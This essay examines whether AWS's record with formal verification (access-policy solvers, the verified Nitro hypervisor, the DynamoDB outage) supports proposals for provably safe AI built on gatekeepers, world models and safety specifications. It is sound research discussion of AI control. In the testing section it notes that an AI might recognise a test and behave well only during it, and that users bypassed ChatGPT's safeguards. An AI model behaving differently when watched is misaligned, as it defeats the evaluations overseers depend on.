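# AWS formal verification and the debate over provably safe AI

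## What the guaranteed-safe AI proposals ask for

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system meets a stated property in every case that a model of the system covers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has used such proofs for ten years and now runs related checks on the output of language models, as AWS's Byron Cook explains in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026). Some AI researchers want to go much further. They propose that powerful AI systems should come with proofs of safety, and call this family of proposals guaranteed safe AI (GS AI).

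Whether AWS's success with proofs makes provably safe AI more believable depends on which part of the job is hard. Someone has to state precisely what the system must or must not do (the specification) and describe the surroundings in which it operates. Then a person or a program has to find a proof that connects the two. AWS's record could show that finding proofs at industrial scale is feasible and still leave open whether anyone can write down what "safe" means for an AI.

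### What a proof establishes

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure for formal verification. An engineer supplies a model of the system, $S$, a model of its environment, $E$, and the property to check, $\Phi$. A program called the verifier then checks whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$ and outputs "yes" or "no". A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools also provide a certificate of correctness with a "yes".

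Suppose the property is that nobody can log in to a machine without valid credentials. Testing a million false passwords shows only that those million fail, whereas a proof about the login program covers every possible input, including those nobody would think to try. But the proof applies only to $S$ in $E$, so an attacker could break in despite a valid proof if the real machine differs from the model or someone persuades the help desk to reset a password.

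A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on without proving. The developers of the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, proved that its C code matches an abstract specification. But according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct and that the hardware works correctly. The research article *seL4* adds the compiler and the boot code to these assumptions. The developers see an explicit list as an advantage, because a sceptic can examine a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. That seems right for a kernel, but for an AI system that controls a power grid or gives people advice, the list must also contain a description of the grid or the people, which is a large item.

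### Proofs attached to code and hardware

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the most sweeping proposal. They argue that humans can be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if they build it to provably satisfy human requirements. Their plan centers on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Compliant graphics chips would enforce this by running only programs with a valid proof, and secure chips in drones, DNA synthesizers and factories would check each sensitive action against a formal rule before allowing it. A terrorist who wanted an AI-designed virus would then meet a barrier at every stage, from the design software to the synthesizer to the drone.

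Producing such code takes four steps:

1. discover the algorithms and knowledge the task requires;
2. write the specification;
3. generate code that meets it;
4. prove that the code meets it.

Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make sure it leaves nothing out. They call writing the code and proving it correct "the two really hard steps", while critics of the proposal consider writing the specification harder.

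Proponents are optimistic about proving because checking a proof is easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the permitted length, so the search can be enormous. Checking a finished proof only requires confirming that each step follows the rules. The proof system Metamath has a 300-line Python checker whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. A powerful, untrusted AI can therefore do the searching. People need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proof or the motives of whatever produced it. This argument is the most solid part of the proposal, and it does not depend on any forecast about AI.

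Tegmark and Omohundro forecast that AI would soon be good enough at the search. They cited a group at Meta that had automatically proved 82.6% of Metamath theorems in 2022, and the gains from splitting a proof into parts. If a proof of length $2n$ divides into two independent halves, the search shrinks from about $2^{2n}$ candidates to $2^n + 2^n$, which for $n = 20$ is a reduction from about a trillion to about two million.

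Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most of the AI systems people finally deploy will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning. Other tools would then use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, to extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to reach AGI level before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers worry would be too late.

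*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* supports the claim in its title with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. The argument covers only what the formal model of the machine includes, and it does not guarantee a proof short enough for anyone to find.

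Tegmark and Omohundro argue that work on provable safety can begin before anyone has formally specified a requirement such as "Don't harm humans", because proving properties that are easy to specify would bring large gains, above all in cybersecurity. That is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves the problem of specifying harm unsolved.

### The gatekeeper

David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed a different design at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) keeps the neural network and asks for a proof about its behaviour in a particular setting. The proof comes from a "gatekeeper", a set of AI components meant to work out the real-world consequences of another AI's behaviour and keep that AI within agreed limits.

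In Dalrymple's account, an evaluator asks a model a finite set of questions, estimates how often the answers are unsafe, and approves the model if the rate is below some threshold $p$. Dalrymple wants the same threshold to hold for every starting condition $C$ in an infinite family of plausible ones. Under the proposal, AI models adapted for the purpose help human experts write a safety specification and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and people audit every change, as in code review. Another adapted model searches for a proof that the autonomous system stays below the threshold under all the modelled conditions, while a training loop changes the system to make such a proof easier to find. A formally verified proof checker examines the resulting certificate, and the operator deploys the system only if the certificate passes.

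The check can also run during operation. Before each action, a fast verifier confirms that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterward. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately, and the previous step's check guarantees that it can recover. By induction, the system as a whole stays safe, even though nobody has verified the neural network itself.

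Dalrymple gives an example of a specification, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

$$\Pr\big[\,\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v \mid \text{AI acts}) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v \mid \text{AI does nothing})\,\big] < 10^{-4}$$

The formula requires a probability below one in ten thousand that the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing is a moral choice, because someone the AI could have rescued but didn't does not count as harmed. The formula is short only because it leaves unspecified the definition of "Harmed" and the model that predicts what happens in each case.

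Dalrymple knew of the objection that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, and made refuting it by demonstration an explicit goal of the programme. The demonstrations were to come from narrow fields such as balancing electricity grids or planning clinical trials. The selection criteria favoured problems that scientists already understand in principle and can predict in principle, where the difficulty is mainly the number of moving parts. Success there would have been a real result, though in territory chosen partly because specification is easier in it. (In 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, reported that ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning strand.)

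### A common definition

In 2024 Dalrymple, Tegmark and Omohundro joined fourteen other researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to describe what their agendas share. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together:

- a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world outside it;
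- a **safety specification**, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which supplies the evidence that the AI meets the specification, given the world model.

The definition also calls for a specification that encodes the risks society is prepared to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of covering too much.

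An appendix defines this formally. A policy $\pi$ chooses the AI's actions from what it has observed and done so far. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification $\psi$ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ falls in a permissible range. Returning a set of distributions allows for cases, such as human behaviour, where nobody can justify any particular probability. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both readable and accurate, so they suggest listing a wide class of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under each of them. In earlier work, Seshia (also one of the seventeen) and colleagues expected that for something like a car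 in city traffic, such broad models would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice.

"Guaranteed" can refer to claims of very different strength. The strongest is a formal proof that the system will always meet the specification, whatever the input. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability cannot be higher if the world model is right. The weakest is an *estimate* of an upper bound on the probability of harm, which converges on the right answer as the computation continues. Dalrymple and colleagues offer it for cases where no one can find a proof or formally define the bad behaviour. This concedes a lot by their own ranking of verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10. A method that would cover every input if it ran forever is at level 6, and they say strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where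 the user knows after a finite time how much remains unchecked.

All of these guarantees are relative to the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting them for possible errors in it. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a million per step, this bound falls to about 37% after a million steps, which an AI that makes many decisions a second would reach quickly.

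### Why not rely on testing?

The case against testing rests partly on past experience. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. The more important problem is that every test assumes that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Such changes are likely over long deployments. Adversaries also look for inputs that testers missed, and an AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, adds that AI systems may exploit situations beyond human experience, which human testers are unlikely to think of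 including.

This is a good argument that testing is not enough, but a weaker one that proof is, because a proof also fails if the world model leaves out the aggressive drivers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this but reply that any safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets outsiders see and challenge them. They also recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is wrong, with a backup ready to take over.

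### The trouble with "harm"

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) acknowledges the difficulty of specification more openly than its critics sometimes admit. It gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

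Measurable proxies do not solve this problem, because a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity, fit many different sets of preferences.

An appendix does define harm. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default level of wellbeing and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The logic is clear, but somebody has to supply the default level and the value of each outcome, and the paper calls applying the definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

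Proponents have several replies to the objection that safety is hard to specify. Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so they face the same difficulty. Better AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. It is also often easier to specify a whole system than one of its parts. For example, no one knows how to define correct recognition of a pedestrian, but "keep a minimum distance from every object" is simple to write down. Some useful specifications are already easy to write, such as requiring that no one can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain listed pathogens. The last two replies seem the strongest because they point to specifications that engineers can write today, but those specifications replace "harm" with something narrower.

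### What the proposals cite from industry

The 2023 paper, the 2024 paper and Dalrymple's programme thesis do not mention AWS or cite its proofs about the cloud. To show that the field is mature, Tegmark and Omohundro note that by 2000 engineers routinely checked chip designs and critical software with SAT and SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any values make a logical formula true. But they also cite seL4, an operating system that people verified only "with gargantuan effort", to argue that AI must take over verification if it is to happen rapidly and at scale. Efforts to verify the Ethereum blockchain are presented as incomplete progress.

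Dalrymple and colleagues refer readers to textbooks on program proofs and chip verification for the history of the field. They cite work on aircraft and self-driving cars to show that engineers can sometimes write a world model by hand when the operating environment is known or controllable. They also cite Rowhammer, an attack in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows, as a reason to extend proofs down to the hardware, through which attackers have broken into formally verified systems.

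One of the applications Dalrymple and colleagues propose, a data centre that runs programs for many customers at once, is very close to AWS's business. The specification asks for efficient allocation, legal compliance and protection against breaches, and the world model includes the isolation of one customer from another. They cite no cloud provider's experience to support the proposal.

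## What AWS has proved about its cloud systems

Most of AWS's proofs about its cloud come from the Automated Reasoning Group, which Byron Cook founded. Cook had earlier built Terminator, a tool for proving that programs eventually finish, and used it to find device-driver bugs that could freeze a computer. He told the AWS Security Blog that he chose the group's name because he wanted to automate all the reasoning in formal verification. AWS employees wrote most of the published accounts of this work, so the figures for scale, effort and results are mostly the company's own.

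### Turning an access policy into a formula

AWS customers control access to their data by writing policies. A policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain users specific actions on specific resources, sometimes only under conditions such as the request coming from a particular network. A request succeeds only if some statement allows it and no statement denies it. Because the statements interact, a customer who overlooks one wildcard can make a private file public.

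AWS built a tool called Zelkova to check these policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate it with a university course that keeps its exam and the answers in a folder called cs240. One policy for the folder has two statements:

- allow everyone to read anything in cs240;
- deny students access to the file Answer.pdf.

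Let $p$ be the person making a request, $a$ the action and $r$ the file. Zelkova translates the policy into a formula that is true exactly when the policy grants the request. In slightly simplified form, with $\wedge$ for "and" and $\neg$ for "not", it reads:

$$Y = (a = \text{read}) \,\wedge\, (r \text{ is in cs240}) \,\wedge\, \neg\,(p = \text{student} \wedge r = \text{Answer.pdf})$$

Suppose the university trusts only requests from its own network. If $n$ is the network a request comes from, then a read request is untrusted when $n \neq \text{university}$. Zelkova passes the solver a formula that asks whether any request is both allowed and untrusted:

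$$Y \,\wedge\, (a = \text{read}) \,\wedge\, (n \neq \text{university})$$

A stranger on another network who asks for ClassRoster.pdf satisfies every part of this formula, so the policy makes the class list public. If the administrator adds the condition $n = \text{university}$ to the "allow" statement, the combined formula requires $n$ both to be and not to be the university's network, which is impossible. When the solver determines that the formula has no solution, it proves that no request can be both allowed and untrusted, without trying requests one at a time.

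The administrator can write the rule about trusted networks as another access policy, without knowing any logic. Zelkova then checks whether the policy being tested ever allows something that the rule does not.

Some mistakes are much harder to spot than a wildcard. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy accepts messages only if "all values" of the sender field equal a particular name. Anyone can post to this queue, although the policy appears to restrict it to one sender. The condition means "if a sender exists, it equals this name", which is true whenever a request has no sender field. Zelkova correctly marks the queue as open to the world.

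Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but real policies are much easier than the worst case. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. Some questions still time out. When that happens in the check for public access to S3, Amazon's file storage service, AWS treats the data as public and blocks access. This protects secrecy but can lock out legitimate users. When AWS tested a newer solver, it answered some questions that the old one could not but timed out on others that the old one could answer, so AWS kept both.

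The paper reported that Zelkova was called between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. More recently, Amazon's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reported that a single open-source solver, cvc5, handles about a billion checks a day across AWS. These figures show that proof can take little enough computing power to run constantly, but they don't measure how many leaks it has prevented.

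A "no solution" answer is reliable only if the formula also matches what AWS's servers do with real requests. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how AWS verified the engine that decides whether to allow those requests. That verification should make a mismatch less likely.

### Who says what is untrusted?

In the university example, an administrator decided which network to trust. AWS found that most customers would not write such a rule, and it addressed this in two ways.

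AWS fixed a definition of "public" that requires no input from the customer. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains that the tool collects the accounts, networks and users that a policy names and treats them as trusted. If the policy grants access to anyone else, it counts as public. Customers can therefore turn on the protection with one click, and *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tool analyses millions of policies a day. The definition is still a convention, and edge cases need care. For example, D'Antoni notes that a policy can look public if the tool counts every internet address as a separate trusted entity.

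AWS's other approach, used in a service called IAM Access Analyzer, was to list who outside a customer's account has access instead of checking whether a policy is correct. The customer then decides whether each finding on this short list is intentional. The list may slightly overstate the access, because AWS preferred simple findings to exact ones, but it leaves nobody out. People find it easier to recognise a mistake on a list than to write a complete rule in advance. The approach works because few enough people can read a given file that they can be listed.

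In the conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, speakers who had built their own simplified version of Zelkova argued that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. The message queue is a counterexample to the strongest version of that claim, since a simple search for wildcards would not reveal what the sender condition means. But one example doesn't show how often customers write policies like that.

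### Encryption, authorization and storage

One of the group's early targets was s2n, AWS's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Cryptography suits formal verification because public standards already define in detail what the code should compute. Someone still has to translate those standards into a formal language, such as Cryptol, which AWS uses to state what a cryptographic algorithm should output.

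Cedar is a newer language in which developers write access rules for their own applications. AWS says it built Cedar with analysis in mind from the start. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the developers first wrote a readable, executable model of Cedar in the proof assistant Lean and proved that the model has key correctness and security properties. They then wrote the production code separately in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and compared it with the model by differential random testing. A program generates random inputs, runs both versions on them and reports any disagreement.

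The proofs therefore apply to the Lean model, and only testing connects that model to the code that customers run. Both the proofs and the testing uncovered subtle bugs before release. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, the computer scientist Will Crichton (2026), an outside observer, calls differential testing a workaround for tools that can verify a model of a system but not the system itself, and hopes that developers will increasingly prove specifications directly about their code. Such proofs would be a stronger result, but Cedar's method lets engineers write fast, ordinary Rust without structuring it to make proofs easier.

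AWS tested the software that stores S3's data extensively but did not prove it correct. Its engineers call this approach lightweight formal methods. The AWS Storage Blog gave two main reasons for it: specifications for such systems are often large and need experts to write them, and the services change every day, so any method of proof has to keep up. According to Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning*, automated tools check each change in hundreds of millions of scenarios before it reaches production. A separate tool, Shuttle, looks for errors that appear only when several parts of the program run at once.

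### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS's most ambitious published proof is about isolating customers who share a physical machine from one another. A program called a hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines, and a flaw in it could let one customer read another's data. AWS moved the job of keeping the virtual machines apart into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which controls all access to their memory, even by the rest of the hypervisor. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor and says it runs on all instances that use Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

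Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what the team proved with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL:

- **Functional correctness:** each operation does what its specification requires. The proof also rules out crashes, endless loops and memory errors.
- **Confidentiality:** an observer cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in a virtual machine's private data, apart from information that the design deliberately releases.
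- **Integrity:** operations on one virtual machine leave the private data of every other one unchanged.

These properties are much more precise than "customers' data is safe", and the confidentiality property took work to define. A virtual machine is useful only if some information can leave it, so the team had to specify which flows the design permits before it could prove that there are no others.

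The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, about 330,000 by 2026. Another tool, Verus, checks Rust code against a specification. Mulligan's team used it with Iris, a logical framework, to verify the locks and barriers that coordinate simultaneous tasks. In *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, Parno (2026) also reports the use of Verus on key components of the engine.

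The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine, although Chong and colleagues and Mulligan both write that it behaves as specified "for all operations". Chong and colleagues say that the proofs cover the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and some handling of memory faults and interruptions. The team still has to extend them to areas such as managing attached devices. Saidi adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, so they would not cover a hardware attack like Rowhammer. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Outside inspection would matter a good deal, since the evidence so far comes from the company that sells the product.

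### What the successes have in common

AWS had the most success verifying systems that its engineers had made simple. Access policies have no loops or arithmetic, which is a large part of why a solver can analyse them without human help. The Nitro team planned for verification from the start and wrote the engine in a subset of Rust small enough for them to define its meaning exactly in Isabelle. Existing software that wasn't designed for verification is harder to verify, as S3's engineers found.

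The engineers also started with a fairly clear idea of what they wanted. Encryption code should follow the standard, and one customer's machine should not read another's memory. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, however, Cook says that getting groups of people to agree on rules is one of the field's biggest challenges, and that Amazon faced it when deciding exactly what its own access policies and virtual networks meant. This was a fairly favourable case, because AWS had invented those rules and had the authority to change them.

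A proof about last month's code may not apply to today's, so AWS also had to make its checks repeatable. Access Analyzer rechecks a policy whenever a customer changes it. The Nitro team uses Kani, an open-source tool that checks Rust code for all inputs up to some bound and, with extra annotations, beyond it. In a campaign to verify Rust's standard library, Kani runs more than 16,000 separate checks for every code change, according to *Kani* (Zech, 2026). Cook says that such repeatable checking has become more valuable now that AI agents write code at Amazon, because the existing tools can check an agent's changes as they would a person's. The large initial effort therefore remains useful as the code changes, provided that the specification doesn't have to change as quickly.

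### The DynamoDB outage

Late on October 19, 2025, Amazon's database service DynamoDB became unreachable in Northern Virginia for almost three hours. Problems in other services that depended on it continued into the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces the failure to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan for those entries, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently. The failure happened in this order:

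1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, then fell far behind.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan while it was live, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The software could not recover from this state, and operators had to repair it by hand.

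According to an automatic transcript that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard said in a conference talk that the team had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but none of the part that caused the outage. The outage therefore shows how much can depend on a part that nobody has verified, rather than showing that a proof failed.

The team then built a model of the failed system in TLA+, a language for describing the states a system can reach, and found that the original design was correct but the code had drifted from it in small details over the years. Howard conceded that a formal model made at the beginning would not necessarily have helped. Guarding against drift requires more than building a model once, because someone or something must keep checking that the code still matches it, as is done for Cedar.

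To repair the system, the team asked Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to compare the production code with the new model. Q found the differences that had led to the failure, but it also found some that were only simplifications in the model, and the engineers had to tell them apart. They corrected the code and ran the comparison again before switching the system back on. This was probably much better than relying on ordinary tests, which Howard said could run a million times without producing the sequence of events that caused the failure, but an AI assistant's judgement that code matches a model is weaker evidence than a proof.

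The later stages of the outage involved different software. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them because it needed DynamoDB to track them. When DynamoDB came back, AWS says, there were so many servers to reconnect that the attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. A proof that the DNS software was correct would not have covered it, because the problem came from how several large systems behaved together under unusual load.

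### Project C2

On November 30, 2026, AWS announced Project C2, which combines language models with automated reasoning to find this kind of rare bug. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the method found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects, ranging from errors that might lose a few bits of data to ones that could take a whole system offline. Brooker does not present these projects as verified systems, so the bugs are not evidence against earlier proofs.

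Brooker says such bugs survive because events can occur in so many different orders. In Paxos, a standard method for getting several machines to agree on a value, the events in a single round among three machines can occur in more than 90,000 orders, even before any messages get lost or repeated. Bugs also tend to collect in the code that handles failures, which rarely runs but matters most when it does.

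AWS itself reported the count of 800, in an announcement of a service it is opening to customers. Still, the count suggests that automated reasoning can be useful long before anyone has a complete specification, because some errors are recognisable whatever the program is for. Finding such errors does not prove that none remain. AWS is also applying the method to three of its most important services, DynamoDB, the Aurora database and the EBS storage system, so it evidently thinks its own cloud may contain more errors.

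## The objection that specification is the bottleneck

AWS's engineers mostly knew what they wanted to prove before they started. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone working on AI safety is in that position. Their objection runs as follows:

1. A proof covers only what its specification and world model describe.
2. For the harms that motivate guaranteed safe AI, nobody has an adequate specification or world model.
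3. Writing these is harder than finding the proof.
4. So cheaper proofs do not remove the main obstacle.

Proponents accept the first claim, since their 2024 definition makes every guarantee relative to a world model. The claim that specifying is harder than proving matters less than it seems to, because if nobody can write down what an AI must not do, proofs won't help however easy they are to find. But the comparison does matter for forecasts. If proving is the harder part, as Tegmark and Omohundro thought in 2023, AI that proves theorems should bring large gains soon.

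### Three gaps

A correct proof can mislead in three ways. The specification may not express what people wanted, the world may behave in ways the world model does not allow, or the running system may differ from its model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality, and calls each gap between them a substantial difficulty.

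The gaps vary enormously in size. All three are narrow for the claim "this storage bucket is not public", where a bucket is a container for files in Amazon's S3. AWS has fixed a definition of "public", although a customer may want something stricter, since a policy that still gives a former contractor access does not count as public. The relevant part of the world consists of requests in a format that AWS designed, and AWS has verified the engine that decides whether to allow them.

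Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposals, uses the example of a DNA synthesizer that must not make anything harmful. People broadly agree on what they want from the machine, so the main difficulty is building a world model that predicts what a new sequence would do inside a human body. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving the synthesizer's DNA safe would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

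"No human is harmed" is hard to specify and prove. People disagree about what harm is, the world model would have to cover everyone the AI's actions might affect, and nobody can yet prove very much about the large neural network in the running system.

### Can a world model be good enough?

Omohundro replies to Dickson that physicists already have equations covering everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has well-tested models and design rules. The equations help less than this suggests, because nobody can start from quantum field theory and work out how water freezes under pressure without consulting experiments. Engineers instead use approximations that hold in limited conditions, then add safety margins. Those approximations are good enough for building chips and bridges, which supports Omohundro's argument for systems that people design. They help much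 less with cells or societies.

His reply about DNA is better. He says that under his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesizer would provably make nothing else. No machine would have to work out which sequences are safe. Whether a sequence is on a list is about as easy to specify as an access policy. This illustrates his general position that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind instead of having to verify existing ones. The board would still have to answer the hard question of which sequences are harmful, and it would do so without a proof, but stopping a rogue AI from bypassing the board would be valuable.

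Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replies that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the system is safe at every temperature below 50, the proof doesn't require the exact value.

Keeping such a model informative is difficult, and Seshia and colleagues doubted it was possible even for a car in city traffic. Engineers can often put useful limits on a temperature or a voltage, but nobody has shown how to put them on what a persuasive message might lead a person to do. Manipulation is one of the dangers proponents have in mind.

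It is also harder to specify that a program cannot damage other systems than to specify that it withstands attack. An engineer shows that a program withstands attack by proving that it behaves as intended on every input, and such proofs are within reach for important software. To show that the program cannot damage anything else, the engineer would need to know the flaws of every system it might contact, since a series of ordinary requests can trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. It is hard to see how anyone would even state that requirement in full.

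### Neural networks and tools

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks its advocates overclaim. He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to prove anything useful about. Treating its rounded floating-point numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the job but make the conclusions irrelevant.

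Omohundro largely agrees about language models and relies instead on a gatekeeper that checks a proof of each proposed action and leaves the network itself unverified. This is a good answer to the problem of size, but safety then depends entirely on the specification that the gatekeeper enforces.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that proponents have only moved the problem, because they must now convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why. Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI may fail and would not remove every AI risk, but argues that it deserves serious investment as part of a portfolio. She also repeats the 2024 paper's advice to monitor systems in use. This is sensible engineering, but the need for monitoring makes "guaranteed" a rather strong word.

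His remaining argument is against building verified software tools in place of generally capable AI. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks, and he thinks tools turn into agents too easily, since someone can ask a tool for the best next action, carry it out, and repeat. Omohundro agrees that this is easy, so he also wants provable controls on hardware. He maintains that an AI could solve anything people want solved by taking formally stated problems and returning solutions with proofs. But someone would have to state those problems formally, and nobody knows how to do that for many of the things people want from AI.

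Hasan (2026) raises a more abstract objection, based on the limits of logic, in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every safe case once the cases become complex enough. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a case $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan shows that, for large enough $n$, a sound verifier can never prove the statement "$x$ complies with the policy and $K(x) > n$". This is because it can't prove $K(x) > n$ even on its own. Compliance may still be easy to prove. For example, a program can check whether a car kept its minimum stopping distance however complicated the scene was. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is close to what Omohundro wants.

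### Proofs have become much cheaper

Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes how much work proofs used to take. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and needed about 165,000 lines of proof. Re-verifying it after its developers added one feature took around a person-year. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to random testing because he could not make proofs scale. He now thinks the best language models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement over earlier ones.

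Tegmark helped to measure this progress in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). In vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and writes both the code and a proof that the code meets it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages, and models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proving to an SMT solver, while Lean requires more explicit proofs.

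The Lean score soon rose. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 of the Lean tasks when it had reasoning, a search tool for existing theorems and up to 50 calls to the model. It solved 24.6% when it had to answer without reasoning first. The thesis leaves out most of the Lean collection because its specifications came from automatic translation of informal documents, from Python programs or from code scraped off the web. Bursuc and colleagues had themselves found a few specifications that trivial programs could satisfy.

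Bursuc and colleagues report, in a widely quoted result, that success at completing proofs of existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts a task as solved if any of the tested models solved it. The best single model reached about 89%, which is still a large improvement.

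*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an AWS system in which an AI agent hands parts of a proof to other agents and combines their findings. EasyProver proved or disproved the statements in all 189 tasks in Verina, a set of small Lean programs. The team then built harder tasks from working Rust code, where proofs must also account for problems such as numbers too large for the space reserved for them. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. Some of the rest may have had no proof, because the task generator deliberately includes some false statements.

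Other results suggest that proving can still be the harder part. VeriContest is a set of Rust programming problems with specifications that experts have reviewed. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems but completed only 14% of the proofs when given both the specification and the code. GPT-5.4's jump from 24.6% to 95.0% is a reason for caution about any single score, because the tools and time a model gets can matter as much as the model. Even so, specifying is not harder than proving for all software, since the proof still has to be done when experts have already written the specification.

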